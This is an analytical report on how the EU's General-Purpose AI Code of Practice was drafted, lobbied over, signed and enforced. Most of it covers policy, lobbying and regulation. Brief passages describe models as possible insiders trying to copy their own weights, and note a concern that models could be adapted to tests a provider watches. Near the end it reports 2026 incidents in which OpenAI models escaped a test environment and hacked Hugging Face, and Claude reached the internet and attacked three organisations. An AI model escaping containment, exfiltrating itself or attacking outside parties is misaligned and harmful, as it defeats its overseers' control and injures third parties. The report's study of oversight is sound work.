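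The final text does not require providers to report a near miss on its own. Providers must consider near misses when they identify risks, and a near miss can be a reason to revise the Framework or the Model Report, in which case the AI Office receives the new version. If a serious incident follows, the provider's report must include any related pattern of near misses it has detected. The AI Office loses the early warning, because the provider decides whether a near miss is serious enough to undermine its earlier conclusions.

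Microsoft got most of what it wanted on near misses, but not the limit to confirmed incidents it had proposed. Microsoft also asked the chairs in its paper to remove the separate adequacy assessment for each model shortly after notification, and the final text has none. Harmful manipulation stayed among the four specified risks, against Microsoft's wishes.

### Whistleblowing

Campos called the loss of whistleblower protection one of the Code's biggest failures. He said the protection was in three of the four drafts and "died in the last draft", probably because a large company had pushed for its removal, though he said he wasn't sure. The texts confirm that the commitment disappeared, but they don't show who was responsible.

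The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* included a separate commitment on whistleblowing, which mainly restated the EU's existing whistleblowing directive. Signatories with more than 50 employees had to set up confidential reporting channels, acknowledge reports within seven days and respond within three months. The third draft was shorter and in one respect stronger. Signatories promised not to retaliate against "any worker" who gave the authorities information about systemic risks, and to remind staff every year of any AI Office mailbox for such reports.

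The final text by Samwald and colleagues has no specific commitment to protect whistleblowers. The protection remains only among the examples of a "healthy risk culture", which signatories must promote. These examples include telling staff every year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. A signatory has promised only to promote the culture, and could point to other signs of it. A company that sacked an employee for writing to the AI Office would have trouble claiming a healthy risk culture, but it would not have broken a specific promise.

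The EU Whistleblower Directive still applies, as the final text acknowledges. Under Article 87 of the AI Act, the directive protects people who report infringements of the Act. The third draft would also have protected an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous but doesn't know of any infringement. Directives take effect through the national laws of member states, so they may be of little help to an employee in California, where several of the largest providers have their headquarters.

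### What the public can read

The second draft required signatories to publish, at a minimum, their Frameworks and Model Reports, or similar documents such as model cards. They could remove details that would increase systemic risk, as well as commercial secrets whose disclosure would do disproportionate harm. Proposed indicators gave them 15 working days to publish a Framework and five days after release to publish a Model Report. The chairs had already softened this commitment because providers said publishing Model Reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act.

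In the third draft, signatories had to publish information only "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation" of systemic risks. The final text keeps that condition and specifies what to publish: a summary of the Framework and of each Model Report, without sensitive commercial information or anything that would weaken the protections. The summary of a Model Report must describe the results of the risk assessment and the protections in general terms. The text sets no deadline for publication, and signatories don't have to publish a report for similarly safe models.

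The cut that matters most to the public was already in the third draft. Under the second draft, companies had to publish by default and justify what they left out. Since the third, a company can argue that publication isn't necessary. The AI Office can disagree, and it can compare the summary with the full report, but journalists and independent researchers don't have the full report.

Campos expected the Code to leave governments much better informed, but was unsure how much the public would learn. Companies avoid publishing estimates of how many people their models might kill, and he doubted that the summaries would include them. He suggested that other jurisdictions, including the United States, could be more specific about what companies must disclose. The public may also learn from independent evaluators, because the Code lets them keep control over the publication of their findings.

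### Risk estimates, security and named responsibility

Despite these losses, Campos considered the Code a large advance on what companies did before. He especially liked its requirement that companies estimate each risk. A model's score of 70 percent on a test about dangerous viruses, for example, is weak evidence of how likely an attack is. He wanted companies to commit to an estimate, such as a 1 to 10 percent chance that someone would misuse the model to kill more than a thousand people. Others could then dispute the number, and governments could decide whether the risk was tolerable.

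The duty is looser than his example suggests. Providers must estimate probability and severity, but Samwald and colleagues accept a verbal score such as "moderate" or "critical", so a company can comply without giving numbers. The Code requires state-of-the-art estimation methods, so the gain depends on whether the AI Office comes to regard numerical estimates as the state of the art.

The second and third drafts required signatories to meet security level SL3 on a scale by the research institute RAND, which means protecting unreleased models from well-resourced criminals and from the company's own staff. The chairs removed the reference to SL3 from the final text but kept much of the substance. Providers set their own security goal, which must cover both groups. The glossary describes the outside attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to a million euros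 and no existing access to the company. Models also count as possible insiders, since they might try to copy their weights elsewhere. Campos considered these requirements effectively the same as SL3.

He thought the protection against insiders was especially demanding, because a company has to assume that any employee might be compromised. By his account, Anthropic had dropped insider threats from its equivalent standard ten days before releasing Claude Opus 4, probably in part because the company wasn't ready. Providers can introduce the protections in stages as a model becomes more capable. They need none of them if someone has already released the weights of a more capable model, since a thief would gain little.

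The rules on responsibility surprised Campos most, because they differed most from existing practice. A signatory must make clear who oversees systemic risk, who manages it, who monitors that work and who checks that the arrangement is adequate. It is sure to comply if it gives oversight to a board committee or another independent body, makes research or product executives responsible for the risks they create, and appoints a separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, to monitor those risks. That executive can't also run research or product development. In this structure, an internal audit function reports to the board or a similar body. Banks and airlines have long worked in roughly this way. A signatory may choose another structure, but must then persuade the AI Office that it works as well.

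## How companies and campaigners pressed the Commission, and who signed

Everyone admitted to the drafting could send written comments. AI model developers could also meet separately with the chairs and threaten not to sign the finished code. Campaigners could use open letters and press articles and, as a last resort, walk out.

### Who could talk to the chairs

In late April 2025, while the chairs were working on the final text, the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner LobbyControl published an investigation of the process. They had interviewed insiders, some of them anonymous, and obtained confidential papers that companies had sent to governments. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that the AI Office invited model providers to dedicated workshops with the chairs. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta,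 Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported guest list. About 350 other organisations had no access to the workshops. Sources said they never received the minutes either, despite a commitment to share them.

The other participants met the chairs in large online meetings. They had to submit questions beforehand through Slido, a polling tool, where others could upvote them. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular, though sources said it sometimes skipped controversial ones. During meetings, participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. This system rewards groups that coordinate their votes, but the AI Office did not share a full list of individual participants. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

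Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a rights organisation, said the organisers told attendees that only minor changes were still possible.

The Commission rejected the criticism. Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said nobody had received "structural favouring" and all participants could engage "through the same channels". The claim about channels is hard to reconcile with the provider workshops, which Caroli and Uuk also describe.

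Google had made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did outnumber developers, but participants never voted on the text, so numbers mattered less than time with the drafters. Some in industry also distrusted the drafters. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, describes the working groups as "led by members of civil society". That description is loose, since the panel included several professors, but some of the chairs did come from non-profits close to the AI-risk groups.

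Consulting providers separately made practical sense, because they know how long a test takes and what a security measure would disrupt, and they may not discuss either openly in front of a thousand people. Caroli and Uuk call the workshops "understandable" because the companies have to implement the rules, and complain only that civil society had no equivalent. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain described the arrangement to the investigators as a possible compromise, because the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society. These AI-risk groups criticised the workshops less strongly than Article 19 did. Still, the AI Office could have held a civil society workshop after the first draft, when more could still be changed.

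### The consultants

The AI Office also hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the Brussels think tank CEPS. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the three prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Summarising is the most sensitive of these tasks, because a chair with hundreds of submissions to read may rely on the summaries.

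All three had ties to providers. Wavestone helped French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Accenture, which bought Intellera that year, works closely with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS had Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, which pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they may be politically problematic. The investigators cited no example of a consultant distorting or omitting a comment.

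The two groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, on 4 June 2025. They argued that the Commission should have rejected the contractors, Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. There is no known ruling. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the Code on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*, but it concerns a complaint by a member of the European Parliament about energy reporting.

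### What the companies asked for

In a confidential paper, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Google and Microsoft sent papers to member states, and both asked the chairs, in identical wording, to move large-scale illegal discrimination to the optional list. The chairs did so in the third draft. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the two companies coordinated, and credits them with the change. Coordination is likely, though they may have copied a text from a shared trade association. The chairs gave their own legal reason for the change, so the sequence doesn't prove that the papers caused it, but it is one of the clearest known cases of companies asking for a specific edit and getting it.

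Copyright seems to have mattered more to the companies than safety did. In a paper for the Swedish government, BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, called copyright the "make or break" chapter. A source at a non-profit working on AI governance told the investigators that companies had resisted external evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The third draft replaced a duty to carry out copyright checks on other people's datasets with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them. If the source is right, the measures that AI-risk groups cared about most survived partly because the companies were fighting harder over copyright.

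The companies also had far more staff than the civil society organisations, many of which relied on one or two people to follow the whole process. Meta spends about €10 million a year on lobbying the EU, and Microsoft, Apple and Amazon about €7 million each, according to *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*, but those sums cover every subject they lobby on.

### The threat not to sign

The Code was voluntary, so companies could refuse to sign it. The Commission needed their signatures. Without them, the AI Office would have to judge each company's method of compliance separately, and its flagship project would look like a failure. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" if the companies stayed out, so the drafters would concede enough to get them to sign. Meta's chief lobbyist said in early 2025 that the company would not sign without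 significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation.

The fullest reply was *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), published on 30 June 2025. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as the Commission's director responsible for fundamental rights, and Oueslati works at The Future Society. They argued that the companies' threat not to sign was weaker than it looked. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the AI Act, and proving compliance by other means takes more work than following the Code. The Commission could also adopt the Code without the companies' signatures, perhaps in a stricter version, and make it the official measure of compliance for every company. They added that American courts might treat a refusal to sign as negligence if a model later caused harm.

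Their first point is correct in law, but it had limited force at the time. The Commission could not fine anyone for another 13 months, and Caroli and Uuk expected a company that didn't sign to face a dialogue before any investigation. The point about American courts is speculative. Adopting the Code for everyone would have properly answered the threat, because a company could then not have escaped the Code by refusing to sign, but the Commission chose only to confirm the Code as adequate. According to the European Ombudsman, the member of Parliament who complained about energy reporting was still asking for a binding act afterwards.

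Nemitz and Oueslati write that the threat worked politically because some EU officials had made Big Tech signatures "the currency of the Code's success", which let a company bargain with its signature whatever the law required of it. They also allege that the Commission gave a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. They cite no evidence for this, though Nemitz may well have had good sources in the Commission.

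### Washington and the calls for delay

The US government added to the companies' pressure on the Commission. Vice President JD Vance warned at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that regulation could "kill" the technology, and that month the Trump administration threatened tariffs over foreign taxes and fines on American technology companies. In late April, Bloomberg reported that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission, calling the Code excessively burdensome and urging a pause in implementing the AI Act. The Commission confirmed that it had received a letter opposing the Code. Caroli and Uuk attribute the Code's two-month delay partly to criticism from the administration and US technology companies. Nemitz and Oueslati suggest that refusing to sign also let a company show support for Washington.

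European companies then asked for more time. On 30 June, 33 startup founders and investors called the Code "incomplete". Three days later, 46 chief executives requested a two-year pause in the rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. They included leaders from Airbus, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz and Philips, according to Pinsent Masons. Companies like these mostly buy AI models or build on them, so they stood to gain from the information the Act makes providers share. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral AI, also signed, although he had said three months earlier that regulation was not Europe's main problem.

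Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that the Commission refused a general pause. The Commission considered giving companies until the end of 2025 to implement the Code, and eventually promised signatories a year of leniency. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 as planned. The chief executives later got part of what they wanted when the EU postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. The postponement did not change the general-purpose rules, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

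### The campaigners' letters, and who walked out

On 25 June 2025, more than 40 academics and organisations wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, urging her to resist pressure to weaken the Code. The signatories included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two Nobel laureates, the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu. CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code* quotes the letter's warning that major providers had "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing".

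The letter had three demands, according to CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice*:

- mandatory third-party testing of models with systemic risk;
- regular reviews of the Code, with a quick way to amend it in an emergency;
- 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the AI Office as a whole.

The letter's first demand matches what AI-risk groups wanted, but that doesn't show the letter was theirs. According to ALLAI's *Open Letter*, the signatories included CAIDP, a research and advocacy group, and the president of ALLAI, a Dutch organisation. The published accounts name only a few signatories, and FLI, SaferAI and The Future Society are not among those named.

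The letter also came late, eight days before the AI Office presented an overview of the final text. Nemitz and Oueslati published their article three days before that presentation, and Caroli and Uuk published theirs on the morning the Code came out. These appeals could help prevent last-minute cuts or a postponement, but they were unlikely to add anything to the Code. Any influence that FLI or The Future Society had on its content must have come earlier, through comments and meetings of which there is little public record.

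The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the process after raising concerns about deepfakes, propaganda and inaccurate information from language models. Others stayed because they feared the Code would be weaker without them. One anonymous representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that staying meant helping to "rubber stamp" the result, but that leaving might lower "the bare minimums". The AI-risk groups probably found this choice easier because they still had something to defend. Loss of control and weapons risks remained on the main list of risks, while disinformation had largely dropped out of it by the third draft.

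### Who signed

The Code drew criticism from both industry and Parliament on the day it was published. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, complained in its statement *AI Act* (2025) of a "disproportionate burden" on providers. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that Brando Benifei, who had negotiated the AI Act for the Parliament, said providers had won important concessions.

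A day later, Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players* reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI were still undecided. By April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the rest are small companies that are unlikely ever to train a model with systemic risk. Apple, which had been invited to the provider workshops, had not signed, and neither had any of the large Chinese developers.

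Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code could harm AI innovation in Europe, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The concessions in the later drafts failed to win over Meta, which had threatened most openly to stay out. They may have helped to persuade Google, but nobody can say whether Google would have refused a stricter text.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and must show by other means that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules. This fits the evidence that copyright was the more sensitive subject. Of the leading American developers, only Meta declined to sign the Safety and Security chapter, which AI-risk groups cared about most.

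### Enforcement

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate providers, order them to correct problems and restrict their access to the EU market. It can also fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. This channel is no substitute for the promise against retaliation that the chairs cut from the Code.

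Shortly before the Commission's AI Act enforcement powers took effect, SaferAI and other organisations urged it in a letter to use them "with confidence and resolve". Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, describes what appears to be the same letter and lists among its signatories Bengio, who had helped to explain the rules as one of the Code's chairs.

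Staffing remains well below what the June 2025 letter demanded. Soares reported that the AI Office had 145 people, 38 of them in its safety team. The Commission had proposed adding 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

FLI's requests on the enforcement rules are much better documented than its requests during the drafting of the Code. In April 2026 it commented on the Commission's draft rules for testing models and conducting enforcement proceedings. Its submission, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), supported giving the Commission access to model weights and to everything a provider's own employees can see. It also supported letting the Commission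 make providers switch off logging, so that they can't watch its tests and adapt the model to them.

Several of FLI's seven recommendations deal with problems the Code left open. FLI asked the Commission to publish summaries of its evaluations and to let civil society submit evidence during proceedings. It also recommended giving evaluators access to models both with and without their safeguards, and more time for complex models. It wanted companies that build on a provider's model to be able to complain confidentially, because the provider could retaliate by raising prices or cutting off access.

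The recommendation on independent experts was more of a compromise. FLI wanted to bar evaluators from having current ties to any provider, and from taking a job with one for a year afterwards. But until August 2028 it would let evaluators come straight from AI companies, because so few other people are qualified. Microsoft had used the same shortage to argue against mandatory external testing.

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 were the first serious test of the Commission's powers. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Experts told Soares that this incident illustrated both loss of control and cyber offence, two of the four risks that every signatory must assess. Hugging Face had called loss of control closer to science fiction 16 months earlier. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet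 during testing and attacked three organisations.

The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

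The Act's exemption for research may cover these incidents. Bloomberg's sources said they could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act applies, because both happened during testing. Both companies signed the Code, which includes commitments to assess risks during training and to secure unreleased models. If the exemption does cover the incidents, the Commission may find it hard to enforce those commitments before a model is on the market.
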